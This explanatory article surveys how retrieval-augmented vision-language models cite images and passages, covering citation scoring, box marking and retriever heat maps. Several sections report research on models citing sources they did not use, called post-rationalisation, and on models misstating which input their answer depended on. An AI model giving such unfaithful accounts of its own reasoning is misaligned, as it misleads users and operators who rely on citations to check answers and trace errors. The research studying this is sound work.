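# Attributing the answers of retrieval-augmented vision-language models to images and retrieved text

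## How these systems produce an answer, and what attributing it can mean

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and writes text in reply. In a retrieval-augmented vision-language model, a search component first fetches passages, pictures or page scans from an outside collection, and the model receives them along with the user's question. Developers add the search mainly because training leaves large gaps in what a model can state about particular things. In *Encyclopedic VQA*, Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues (2023) asked PaLI, a vision-language model with 17 billion parameters, for details about species and landmarks shown in photographs, such as who founded a monastery. PaLI answered 13.0% of the questions correctly. PaLM, a language model that cannot take in images, answered 87.0% correctly when the researchers gave it the section of Wikipedia containing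 the answer.

Attributing an answer means identifying its source, which may be particular retrieved items, a part of the image, or something the model learned in training. Mensink and colleagues counted attribution among the built-in benefits of retrieval because the retrieved text comes with the answer. But retrieving a passage only makes it available to the model, and the answer may not have come from it.

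Suppose a user photographs a church and asks what year it was completed. The collection holds passage A, which is about that church and gives the date 1893, and passage B, which is about a nearly identical church and gives the date 1911. The model may also have learned the date in training. If it replies "1893", the user cannot tell from the reply alone whether the date came from passage A or from model memory, meaning what the model learned in training and can state without the image or the retrieved items.

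### From photograph to prompt

The retriever searches the collection, and the generator writes the answer. In advance, an encoder turns every item in the collection into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar items get similar lists. When a photograph and question come in, the retriever encodes them in the same way and ranks the items by similarity. *CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs, one with a single embedding space shared by text and images, where a photograph can match a passage directly, and one with a separate index for each kind of item. A reranker, a second model that re-scores the best candidates, often follows. All these scores measure how well an item fits the query, so they explain why the system retrieved it but not whether the answer used it.

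The words "this church" don't name the building, so a text search on the question alone would return passages about churches in general. *RoRA-VLM* (2024) therefore searches in two stages. It first finds the images most similar to the user's, along with the names and descriptions attached to them. It then adds a name and description to the question and searches for matching text passages. If the most similar image shows the lookalike, the second stage will retrieve accurate text about the wrong building.

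These systems routinely have difficulty with lookalikes. The hardest cases for the recognition system in *WikiCLIP* (2026) often involve things that look very similar, and *Ground Then Rank* (2026) gives this problem as a reason current models still struggle with encyclopedic questions. Researchers now deliberately include lookalikes in test collections and training data. For each target, the test collection in *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) includes three pictures drawn at random from the ten most similar and three texts chosen the same way. *Beyond Visual Similarity* (2026) trains a retriever with misleading examples found among the 50 most similar images. Mensink and colleagues built a prototype on Google Lens, an image search service, which found the right Wikipedia article 47.4% of the time.

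The system keeps only a few of the retrieved items. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) describes one visual question answering (VQA) system that narrows 20 candidate entities to 3, and others that pass on the top 5 or 10 articles. Software then assembles a prompt. According to the review by Davis, Sadiq and colleagues (2025), *Augmented Vision-Language Models*, pasting retrieved text into the prompt is the main technique among systems that add outside information at the input stage; others feed the retrieved material in as vectors. A single model can also handle both retrieval and answering. *Retrieval-Augmented Visual Question Answering via Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines* (Long, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model generates the identifiers of the documents to retrieve and then writes the answer.

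The wording of the prompt affects which sources an answer can draw on. The prompt in *ReAG* (2025) contains the question, then a line suggesting that the following paragraphs may be useful, then the paragraphs. The word "may" leaves the model free to answer from memory. Khan and Bhuyan's *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) uses a stricter prompt in its text-only experiments, with instructions to use only the numbered passages and to reply "I don't know" when they are insufficient. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) The model may not follow these instructions, so an investigator still has to test whether it did.

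Other systems search for page images instead of text about a photograph. Their collections hold scans or renderings of reports, manuals and slides, each stored as a picture that preserves its tables and layout. The user typically types a question without supplying a photograph. The retriever matches the question against the pages, and the generator receives the best matches as images. Cai and colleagues list such visual documents alongside photographs and articles as the contents of recent large collections. In the church example, the user asks about the image and the evidence is mostly text, so the attribution names a passage and perhaps the façade features used to identify the building. When the answer comes from a scanned annual report, the image itself is the evidence, and the attribution has to name a page and a line or table cell on it.

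### From prompt to answer

The generator works on tokens. For text, a token is a word or a piece of one, and the model represents each token by a vector. For an image, a vision encoder divides the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each, and a further layer converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses. A picture 336 pixels square, cut into patches 14 pixels square, yields 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. The language model then processes the image tokens of the façade and the text tokens of passage A in one sequence, with the same computation. Each image token usually also contains information from outside its own patch, because the vision encoder mixes in information from the rest of the picture.

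Attention is the operation by which one token takes information from others. In every layer the model computes three vectors for each token, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

a(i, j) = exp( q(i)·k(j) / √d ) ÷ Σ exp( q(i)·k(m) / √d ), with the sum over all m ≤ i,

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights of token *i* are positive and add up to one. The layer multiplies each value vector v(j) by its weight and adds the results, and the sum feeds into the new vector for token *i*. A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

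The condition m ≤ i is the causal mask, which lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the order of the prompt matters. *When RAG Hurts* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the common order as image, question, retrieved text. In that order, the vectors for the image tokens are the same whatever the user asks. The question tokens can use information from the image but, as Zhao and colleagues point out, not from the passages that come after them. Passage tokens can use information from both the image and the question. By the upper layers, the vector for "1893" in passage A may therefore already contain information from the photograph.

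At the end of the sequence, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software picks one token, often the most probable, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model writes "1893" as two tokens, "18" with probability 0.9 and "93" with probability 0.7, the answer has probability 0.63. Researchers usually work with the logarithm because it turns products into sums. The log-probability of this answer is ln 0.9 + ln 0.7 ≈ −0.46. The log-probability can change even when the printed answer stays the same. For example, if removing passage A lowers the probability of "1893" to 0.21, the model may still print "1893", but the answer is a third as likely and its log-probability has dropped by ln 3, about 1.1.

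### Two routes for the image, and model memory beside them

The photograph enters this process at two points. It helps decide which passages the retriever fetches, and it helps the generator choose between them. A formula in *Retrieval Augmented Visual Question Answering with Outside Knowledge* (2022), taken over from an earlier design for text, shows both:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), with the sum over the fetched items z.

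Here *y* is the answer and *x* the input, photograph and question together. The first factor is the probability that the retriever assigns to item *z*. The second is the probability that the generator assigns to the answer when it has that item. The input *x* appears in both. (The 2022 system first converted the image into text, which does not alter the structure.)

The photograph can affect the answer through the retriever and through the generator, and the two effects can differ in size. In an invented example, the retriever gives passage A probability 0.7 and passage B 0.3. The generator, which also sees the photograph, answers "1893" with probability 0.9 when it has passage A and 0.2 when it has passage B, so the total probability of "1893" is 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. If the photograph is hidden only from the retriever, the retriever can no longer tell the churches apart and gives each passage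 0.5, so the total falls to 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. If the photograph is hidden only from the generator, and this lowers the 0.2 to 0.1 but changes nothing else, the total falls to 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. Most of the photograph's influence in this example is through retrieval, and an experimenter who covered parts of the picture only for the generator would miss it.

Systems that put all the passages into one prompt do not compute this sum. Once the retriever has chosen the items, its probabilities have no further effect, except where they set the order. The generator receives passages A and B in the same sequence and must determine how much to use each, partly by comparing the text with the picture.

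Some systems have only the first route. In the *Encyclopedic VQA* prototype that used PaLM, Google Lens named the subject of the photograph, the system looked up the matching Wikipedia article, and PaLM answered from text alone. PaLM therefore could not use the photograph to check whether the section it was given concerned the right building. A chest X-ray system that Davis and colleagues describe works the same way. It uses the X-ray to find similar radiology texts, and a language model writes the report from those texts. Because the language model never receives the X-ray, it makes no sense to ask which region of the image the model relied on; regions can affect the report only by influencing which texts the search finds.

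An answer can also come from the model's memory, which does not appear in the prompt. The PaLM prototype answered 82.3% of questions correctly when it found the correct section and 20.7% when it found a wrong one. The second figure is about the same as the 19.7% that PaLM scored on the whole question set without retrieval. In a separate test, Mensink and colleagues gave PaLM only the name of the thing in the photograph, with no article, and it answered 31.0% of questions correctly, by recall or by a good guess. Some newer systems choose whether to search. The agent in *Learning to Search* (2026) answered one landmark question from the picture without calling any tool.

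In *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models*, Carragher, Jha and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this. They used WebQA, a benchmark whose questions require one or two retrieved images, and counted how often a system answered correctly although its retriever had failed. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 59% of the time when it had selected the correct sources and 26% of the time when it had not. A model that the researchers had trained on WebQA still answered 59.5% of questions correctly when they gave it randomly chosen wrong sources. Carragher and colleagues call the measure a proxy for memorisation, but it is a loose one, because their scoring covers yes/no answers, colours, shapes and numbers, which a model can sometimes guess. They also found that some sources labelled as wrong do contain the answer, so part of the apparent memorisation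 is ordinary use of those sources.

### Support, influence and stated attribution

"Attribution" has at least three meanings in this literature. The first is support. A source supports an answer if a reader could establish the answer from it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this into a test in which human judges decide whether a generic reader would affirm "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the source and *s* is the statement. The statement must first make sense on its own, so judges can't test "He was 25 years old" until someone expands it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

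For the church, this expansion requires the photograph, because only the photograph shows which church "it" refers to in "It dates from 1911". Support for an answer about an image therefore depends on the passage and the image together. A checker who compares only texts will find a church and the date 1911 in passage B and accept the passage as support. A similar mistake can happen with numbers. In *Learning to Search*, the text retrieved for one building gave both its height and its elevation above sea level, and only one of them answers the question.

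Whether a source supports an answer does not depend on how the model works. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) note in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that the same supporting sources would still apply if a different model produced the same output. They call this "corroborative" attribution and distinguish it from "contributive" attribution, which concerns how much a source mattered to a particular model. They define the contributive kind for training data, by comparing the model with a counterpart trained without the document. Influence is the same idea applied to the images and retrieved items in the prompt. A source influences an answer if changing or removing it would change the answer or its probability, and removal tests are meant to measure this directly. Influence can also be negative. If passage B lowers the probability of "1893"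 from 0.8 to 0.6 and the model still answers "1893", B has influenced the answer without supporting it.

Stated attribution is what the model presents as the basis for its answer, such as a citation marker after a sentence or a box drawn on the photograph. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, class citations written along with the answer as self-explanations. These can be wrong about how the model produced the answer. A stated attribution is faithful if it matches the sources' actual influence on the answer. Citation benchmarks have mostly scored whether the cited source supports the statement, which is easier to judge without looking inside the model.

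Authors use "grounding" for support, influence and stated attribution. Rashkin and colleagues mention the "groundedness" of a response in external evidence when they discuss support. Zhao and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use "visual grounding" for a model's ability to anchor its answer in visual evidence rather than locate objects in a picture. Their meaning is closer to influence. Khan and Bhuyan describe a model that marks the exact words "it grounds on", which is a stated attribution. "Faithfulness" also varies in meaning, and some papers use it for plain support. A claim that a system gives grounded answers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test the researchers ran.

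A passage can support an answer without having helped produce it. For example, a model may answer "1893" from memory while passage A in the prompt gives the same date. Deleting A then changes neither the reply nor its probability. An auditor who finds A in the log, with that date in it, will wrongly conclude that the system worked from its sources. The mistake comes to light when a historian corrects the date in A and the system still answers 1893. However, deletion can miss a passage that the model did use, because the model might take the date from A when A is present and fall back on memory when it is gone. Wallat and colleagues allow for this by expecting that altering the relevant information in a faithfully cited document will change either the statement or, if the statement stays the same, the process behind it. Only a change in the statement is visible in the output.

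In the opposite case, a wrong passage determines the answer. The retriever ranks the lookalike first, the generator takes the date from passage B, and the reply is "1911". Without B, the model would have answered 1893. B influenced the answer but does not support it once the photograph counts as part of the question. Cai and colleagues found that existing systems can likewise do worse than a model with no retrieval when the search misses necessary evidence and brings in distracting material. If the model also cites B, the citation is not faithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition, which requires that the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. The citation is faithful under the looser definition, which requires only that it match the influence. The looser definition seems better for finding faults, because this citation leads a checker to the misidentified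 church, whereas a citation of passage A would have hidden the error.

In the remaining case, the model answers "1893" from memory and then cites whichever passage looks suitable. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. If the model cites passage A, its output is identical to that of a model that took the date from A. It can also cite a passage that merely contains the right word. In their example, a model recalls that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife.

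To test for this behaviour, they took short phrases from a model's answers, appended them to other passages and asked again. Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter text model built for retrieval, then cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random, and in 57% when the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller text model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control run without the planted words. In one of their cases, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. After they copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead.

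For relevant but uncited passages, this happened with 14.0% of claims on one set of Wikipedia-based questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two others, and 2.9% on questions about other web text. The gap between these figures and 57% has no single explanation, since the studies used different models and counting methods. The 2024 study left out cases in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer. Khan and Bhuyan object to that filter because the phrase reappeared in 60–74% of answers even when nothing had been planted. Both studies used text-only models, so neither figure can be applied to a model that also has a photograph in its prompt. The test can show that a citation tracks a string of words, but it does not identify the source of the answer. The name Heath Ledger may have come from the model's memory or from the article about him, which was already in the prompt.

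## Citations and marked regions given with the answer

A generator can write its evidence token by token, as it does its answer. The simplest form is a document number at the end of each sentence. Song, Park and Kim (2026), in *MAVIS*, set a task in which the model answers a question about a user's photograph in several sentences, each citing retrieved passages and images by number. When a number refers to an image, the reader still has to work out which part of the image matters.

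*VISA* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to mark the part of a page that supports the answer. The model receives a typed question and one or more page screenshots. It writes the answer, the identifier of the relevant page if there are several, and the coordinates of two corners of a box, which software then draws on the page. The model generates the coordinates as ordinary output tokens, and they do not measure what it attended to, although other methods do compute attributions from attention.

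The model learns to write coordinates by imitating examples. For the Wiki-VISA collection, Ma and colleagues started with questions whose answers annotators had already located in a paragraph, table or list on a Wikipedia page. They rendered the pages again and drew a box around that element. For a second collection, made from biomedical papers, they chose a region first and had a large vision-language model write a question and answer about it. In both collections, the target box marks where a reader can find support for the answer, so training gives the model no information about which regions influence the answers it generates.

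Some questions need more than one page. To find out which university the director of *Inception* attended, a reader first has to find out who directed the film. In *Chain of Evidence*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write one entry for each step, with a sub-question, a page identifier and one or more boxes. They present this as attribution for systems that search repeatedly. In their experiments, however, the model received five screenshots at once, with the necessary pages mixed with distractors, and wrote the whole chain in a single pass. The chain is therefore an account of a line of reasoning, not a log of searches the system carried out.

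All these designs output the answer and the evidence together. *VisRAG2.0* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts the evidence first. Its model looks at the three best-matching pages, describes them, writes a note for each page recording anything relevant to the question (or that nothing is), reasons over the notes and then answers. Because of the causal mask, a citation marker cannot affect the sentence before it, but these notes can affect the answer that follows them. However, the page images stay in the prompt while the model writes the answer, so it can still bypass its notes and take the answer directly from a page or from memory. An experimenter could test for this by changing "1893" to "1903" in a note and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

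### Citation precision and recall

Song and colleagues score citations with two measures. Citation recall is the degree to which each sentence has support from all the documents it cites, taken together. Citation precision is the degree to which each cited document supports the sentence by itself. For an answer with *n* sentences,

recall = (1/n) · Σ s(a(i), C(i))

precision = (1/n) · Σ [ average of s(a(i), c) over every document c in C(i) ],

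where a(i) is a sentence, C(i) is the set of documents it cites, and *s* is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

Suppose a system answers the question about the church in two sentences. The first, "The church was completed in 1893", cites passage A and an undated black-and-white photograph, C. The second, "Its two towers are of red brick", cites only C. Together, A and C fully support the first sentence, so it scores 1. The photograph shows two towers but no colours, so the second sentence scores 0.5, and recall is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75. For precision, A scores 1 on the first sentence and C scores 0, an average of 0.5. The second sentence again scores 0.5, so precision is (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5. If the system drops the citation of C from the first sentence, precision rises to 0.75 and recall stays at 0.75.

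This version of precision gives low scores to sources that support a sentence only in combination. If a sentence needs a picture to identify the building and a passage to establish the date, neither source can score more than 0.5 alone, so precision for that sentence is at most 0.5 even when recall is 1. Answers about images often need this kind of joint support.

The citation scores do not catch a more serious error, in which the answer describes the lookalike church instead of the one in the photograph. Suppose the first sentence is "The church was completed in 1911" and cites passage B. The function *s* does not take the user's photograph as an input, so a judge can give the sentence full marks, and both measures are then 0.75, the same as for the correct answer. Song and colleagues separately score relevance to the photograph and agreement with a reference answer, and the second score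 would probably catch the mistake.

### How well models cite pictures

The MAVIS collection has 157,586 question-answer pairs from Reddit. Each question came with an image, and a long comment served as the answer. The researchers removed every pair whose question at least one of four language models could answer without the image. For the test set of 1,000 pairs, human annotators checked which documents supported which facts. GPT-4.1 then scored the models' citations. On 600 answers that people also rated, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.90 for recall and 0.80 for precision.

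Song and colleagues tested four models, LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with five retrieved documents per question. They combined precision and recall into a score for "groundedness", which here means support. The models scored between 66.7% and 79.1% with a collection of text only, and between 17.0% and 53.1% with images only. With a mixed collection, overall scores were close to those for text, but average citation precision for image documents fell from 46.9% to 26.8%, while precision for text documents fell only from 75.2% to 71.9%.

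These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the absolute figures are probably out of date. The judge, GPT-4.1, is also a vision-language model. Its correlation with human raters was computed over the text, image and mixed settings together, so that correlation alone does not show that it judges images as reliably as passages. But errors by the judge alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

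Song and colleagues think that a model that has already seen the question reads into a picture whatever a plausible answer needs. To test this, they had each model first write down the facts in each document without seeing the question or the user's photograph, and then answer from those facts. Precision for image documents in the mixed setting rose from 26.8% to 56.0%. That fits their explanation, but the extra step also turned the pictures into text, which the models cite better anyway, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

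They also report that models "use" a smaller share of the retrieved images once text is available. In one test, GPT-4o used 58.2% of five image documents, and 26.3% after the researchers added one text document. "Use" here appears to mean that the answer cites the document. If so, the figures measure only citation, and an uncited image may still have influenced the answer.

### How well models mark regions

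The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the model's box and the annotated box divided by the total area they cover. For example, on a scanned guidebook page, an annotated box 600 pixels wide and 200 high might surround the paragraph with the date 1893. If the model marks this paragraph and the 300 pixels below it, the shared area is 120,000 square pixels and the combined area is 300,000, so the IoU is 0.4. A reader would find the date in the model's box, but Ma and colleagues require an IoU of 0.5 and would count the box as wrong. Liu and colleagues would count it as right because they accept an IoU of 0.3, or any box whose centre falls inside the annotated region. Percentages from different papers are therefore not comparable.

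Without special training, Qwen2-VL-72B answered 60.4% of the Wiki-VISA questions correctly and placed 1.5% of its boxes correctly. Ma and colleagues trained a model about a tenth of that size, which reached 65.2% for answers and 54.2% for boxes when it received only the right page. With three pages to choose from, the figures fell to 41.8% and 32.3%. With one page, it placed 75.6% of boxes correctly when the evidence was a passage near the top of the page, 50.1% when the passage was further down, and 36.8% for tables, lists and other material. A model trained only on the biomedical papers placed 0.2% of its boxes correctly on Wikipedia pages.

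Ma and colleagues examined 50 errors. In 43 of them the model marked the wrong part of the document, in 4 it drew the box badly, and in 3 it marked a unit of a different size from the annotators', such as one table cell.

On the multi-step Wikipedia questions of Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 81.2% correctly without special training but located the evidence in only 31.7% of cases. Their own trained model, with 8 billion parameters, answered 82.3% correctly and located the evidence in 80.4%. On presentation slides, the two models again answered about equally well (58.5% and 58.8%), but GPT-5 located the evidence much less often (34.1% against 61.0%). Liu and colleagues conclude that answering and attributing are separable abilities, and these results support that conclusion. A misplaced box is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the page. GPT-5 may well have taken many of its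 answers from the right paragraphs but been unable to write the coordinates.

A model can also choose the right documents and still give the wrong answer, so choosing them correctly doesn't show that its reasoning was sound. On questions that require an inference from family relations or similar rules, the trained model chose the right pages in the right order 99.5% of the time but gave the right answer only 30.5% of the time.

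### Training that rewards citations

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCite-RL*, went beyond imitation and used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a question and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Their model searches for a page image, crops it one or more times, and then writes an answer and a box. The reward is

R = V · ( α·retrieval + β·answer + γ₁·IoU + γ₂·coverage ),

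where *V* is 1 if the attempt follows the required format and 0 otherwise, and the Greek letters are weights. The IoU term applies to the final box. Coverage applies to the last crop and is the share of the annotated region that the crop contains. The oversized guidebook box, used as a crop, would have a coverage of 1.

On Wiki-VISA, the 7-billion-parameter version answered 60.0% of questions correctly, with an average IoU of 36.1%. When the researchers removed both citation rewards, accuracy fell to 54.2% and IoU to 20.6%. With the coverage reward but no reward for the final box, IoU fell to 13.2%, because the model learned to make large crops that were sure to include the evidence. Zhao and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy and IoU with both rewards as a sign that citing and answering reinforce each other. However, a version trained without a reward for correct answers had the highest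 IoU, 41.7%, but an accuracy of 53.2%, which shows that training can improve the stated attribution while making the answers worse.

The citation reward compares a box with an annotated region, so a model that answered from memory and then searched for the matching paragraph would earn the full reward. The examples used in preliminary training also started from the answer. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct answer and coordinates, then had it write example runs of searching, cropping and answering. The model thus began by imitating searches written by another model that already had the answer. This doesn't show that the trained model also starts from the answer, but it does mean that a sequence of search, crop and answer is weak evidence that the answer came from the crop.

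Because IoU measures only position, they also had a language model judge whether the marked region contained enough evidence for the generated answer, without unnecessary material. The trained 7-billion-parameter model passed on 44.8% of the Wiki-VISA questions, compared with 22.8% for the strongest earlier method. If both scores cover the same questions, the model answered at least 15% of them correctly but marked a region that the judge found inadequate.

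In VisRAG2.0, Sun and colleagues reward each stage separately. A score for the quality of the notes affects only the tokens of the description and the notes, and a score for the answer affects only the reasoning and the answer. On average over five benchmarks, the trained model was about 19% more accurate than the model they started from, a gain that includes the effect of 60,000 worked examples. They describe the answer reward as a check that the model derives its answer from what it recorded, but the output alone doesn't show whether the answer was derived from the notes or just happens to agree with them.

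### From "the source supports it" to "the model used it"

Citation precision and recall cannot detect post-rationalisation, in which a model cites a source that supports its answer but that it did not use to produce the answer. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that the model used a source it cites. The first evidence against inferring use from support came from text-only models, in planted-word experiments by Wallat and colleagues and by Khan and Bhuyan.

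One VISA test comes close to checking whether an answer came from the region marked on a page image. For some questions, Ma and colleagues withheld the page with the answer, and the model was supposed to reply "No answer". The 7-billion-parameter model did so 82.2% of the time on Wiki-VISA. In another 8.8% of cases it gave the correct answer anyway. Ma and colleagues suggest that it had memorised the answer, hallucinated it, or found it on one of the other pages. If the model had memorised the answer, a well-placed box on the right page would have looked like the answer's source, even though the model could answer without that page.

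Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, asked models directly which input their answer had depended on and then checked by removing inputs. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open-weight models with 2 to 35 billion parameters. The researchers supplied all the inputs themselves, so no retriever was involved. On three of the four tasks, one input was text and the other an image:

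- naming the genres of a film from a plot summary and a poster (300 films);
- deciding whether a mathematical function is even, odd or neither, from a formula and a plot (384 items);
- computing the maximum flow through a network from a table of capacities and a drawing (128 items).

The fourth task had 55 questions about driving scenes, with six camera views split into two sets of three.

With both inputs present, the model gave its answer and also stated what it would have answered from each input alone. In separate runs with a plain prompt, the researchers gave it both inputs, then only the first, then only the second. One rule converts the answers into an attribution:

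D = the set of inputs *m* for which (answer from *m* alone) = (answer from both).

If *D* contains one input, that input alone was decisive. If it contains both, either would have been enough. If it is empty, neither input alone reproduces the answer, so the rule counts both as needed. The researchers applied the rule separately to the model's stated attribution and to its actual behavior.

Suppose the model answers "1893" for the church when given the photograph and passage A. If it also answers "1893" with passage A alone but "I don't know" with the photograph alone, the rule attributes the answer to the text. If it answers "1893" in both single-input runs, the rule returns "either", although the photograph contains no date, because the model recognised the building and remembered the date. This can matter a good deal in practice, since one open-weight model reached 93% of its full score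 on the film task from the film's title alone. An "either" result therefore describes the model's behaviour and doesn't imply that each input contains the answer.

The results for the film task, pooled over the ten models, were as follows.

| Attribution | According to the model | According to the separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Image alone | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either sufficed | 28.6% | 19.6% |
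| Both were needed | 14.3% | 38.0% |

The models credited the plot summary too often and reported joint dependence much too rarely. On the two mathematical tasks, where text and image carry the same information, they claimed that either was enough for 92.6% and 88.3% of items, but in the runs this was true for only 80.9% and 54.6%. Because these are overall shares, they show which attributions models overuse but not how often a model attributed an individual answer correctly.

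In a second experiment, which ran in the other direction, the model received one input, answered, predicted its answer if it were also given the other input, and classified its input as sufficient or insufficient. The researchers then supplied the missing input. In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and input, answers changed more often than the model had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed. On the film task, the median share of answers predicted to change was 9.6%, and the median share that changed was 70.1%. On the network task, the figures were 0% and 34.4%. When a model classified its input as insufficient on the film task, it was usually right (a median of 77.6% of the time), but it had done so for only 13.9% of the answers that later changed.

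Part of this change is unrelated to the missing input. Among the open-weight models, switching from the plain prompt to the one that asks for a self-report altered 59.8% of the film answers in the median single-input case, even though the input stayed the same. Genre lists change easily because one added genre counts as a new answer. When Javadov and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same prompt on both sides, the median change was still 60.6% or 71.0%, depending on the prompt, compared with a prediction of 8.8%. They say they cannot separate the effect of the restored input from a general sensitivity to any change of input. Some of the 38.0% in the table may likewise reflect instability rather than joint dependence. The difference is clearer in the network task, where changing the prompt altered 17.4% of single-input answers and restoring the input altered 34.4%.

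The prompt's wording also affected the models' predictions. The standard prompt told models that they were expected to repeat their answer whenever the missing input would add nothing. For two large open-weight models, removing this sentence raised the median predicted change on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%, compared with an actual figure of 68.8%. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in two small models barely changed the overall gap between predicted and actual changes.

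Self-reports did better than removal runs on the driving scenes. For most of these questions, annotators had recorded which camera view contains the evidence. When a model reported a single set of cameras, it matched the annotated set in 97.3% of cases, compared with 86.9% for the removal runs. The sample is small, and the two percentages cover different subsets of the questions. But the result makes sense if the two methods measure different things. A model can be good at recognising where the evidence for an answer lies (support) and poor at reporting what its own answer depended on (influence). Citation training uses annotated passages and boxes, which teach the model to recognise support.

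### What a supporting citation is good for

Someone who wants citations for checking answers can accept all of this and still find the citations adequate. If passage A gives the date 1893 and is about the church in the photograph, the answer is right, whether the model read the date, remembered it or guessed. Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution requires only that the source support the answer, and Ma and colleagues likewise justify their boxes by the effort they save a reader who wants to verify an answer. Similarly, a historian who knows a date by heart and looks up a reference afterwards has not misled anyone, because a footnote is meant to support the date, not to show how the historian learned it.

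For a single answer, this reply seems correct, provided that the reader opens the source and compares it with both the photograph and the sentence. Whether people who see such evidence catch more errors is a separate, empirical question. The reply also requires the citation to be a fair sample of what the system retrieved. If the collection contains a parish record that dates the church to 1895, a model that remembers 1893 can cite passage A and leave the record out. The reader then confirms the date in A and never learns of the disagreement. Precision and recall are unaffected, because neither counts uncited documents.

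When an answer is wrong, the people who run the system need to know whether the search, a document or the model's memory caused the error. A citation that merely supports the answer can lead them to correct a passage that the model never used.

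## Which parts of an image or page led to its retrieval

When a wrong date comes from passage B, which is about the lookalike church, the system's operators need to know what in the photograph made the retriever choose B. Many retrievers turn each picture into a single vector, and the similarity between two vectors does not show which regions mattered. Some retrievers for page images instead store a vector for every patch, so software can break their scores down into patch-by-patch similarities and display these as a heat map over the page.

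### How late interaction scores a page

*ColPali* (2024) presents a retriever of this kind, with the same name as the paper, and *Towards High-Performance Multimodal Discovery* (2026) applies it to digital library volumes. ColPali divides a page into 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches and computes a vector of 128 numbers for each. It also computes a vector for each token of the user's question. It compares the two sets by late interaction, a method from a 2020 text-search model called ColBERT. The retriever encodes pages and questions separately and brings their vectors together only at the end, so the system can store the page vectors in advance and reuse them for every question. The score of page *d* for question *q* is

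The late-interaction score between a query q and a page d is LI(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ ⟨E_q(i), E_d(j)⟩. For each query token i, it takes the largest inner product between the token's vector and any of the page's vectors, indexed by j, then adds these maxima over all the query tokens.

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between two vectors when both have length one. Each query token takes the patch that matches it best, and the score is the sum of these best matches. Suppose a question has two tokens, "church" and "completed", and a page has three patches:

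| Query token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "church" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| "completed" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The score is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6.

The heat map for a query token uses that token's row in the same table to colour each patch by its similarity to the token. The map for "church" is therefore brightest at patch 2, and the map for "completed" at patch 1. *ColPali* shows an example with the question "Which hour of the day had the highest overall electricity generation in 2019?" and a page with a chart. For the token "hour", the bright patches cover the words "hourly" and "hours" and the horizontal axis, although the retriever has no separate text-recognition step.

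A patch can be bright on a map without adding anything to the score. *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (Georgiou, 2025) merges the maps for all the tokens into one by giving each patch its highest similarity to any of them. In the table, the merged values are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6. Patch 3 looks almost as important as patch 1, but it is not the best match for any token, so deleting its vector would leave the score at 1.6. Deleting the vector of patch 2 would lower the score to 1.1, because the best remaining match for "church" would be patch 3. Deleting the vector of patch 1 would lower the score only to 1.5, even though patch 1 supplies 0.7 of it.

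Retrieval also depends on the other pages in the collection. If another page has maxima of 0.9 for "church" and 0.5 for "completed", it scores 1.4. The first page scores 0.2 higher, entirely because of "completed", even though the brightest patch on its map belongs to "church". To explain why the retriever ranked one page above another, an investigator should therefore compare the maxima for each token across both pages, because a map of one page doesn't show where the scores differ.

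Some parts of the score do not appear on the map. Along with the patches, ColPali stores vectors for six tokens of a fixed text instruction, and a query token's best match may be one of those. ColPali also appends five special tokens to every question, and their maxima are included in the sum although they do not correspond to any word the user typed. *NeoMME* (2026), which describes a newer retriever and reuses ColPali's maps, acknowledges that its score also includes positions that do not correspond to any spot on the page.

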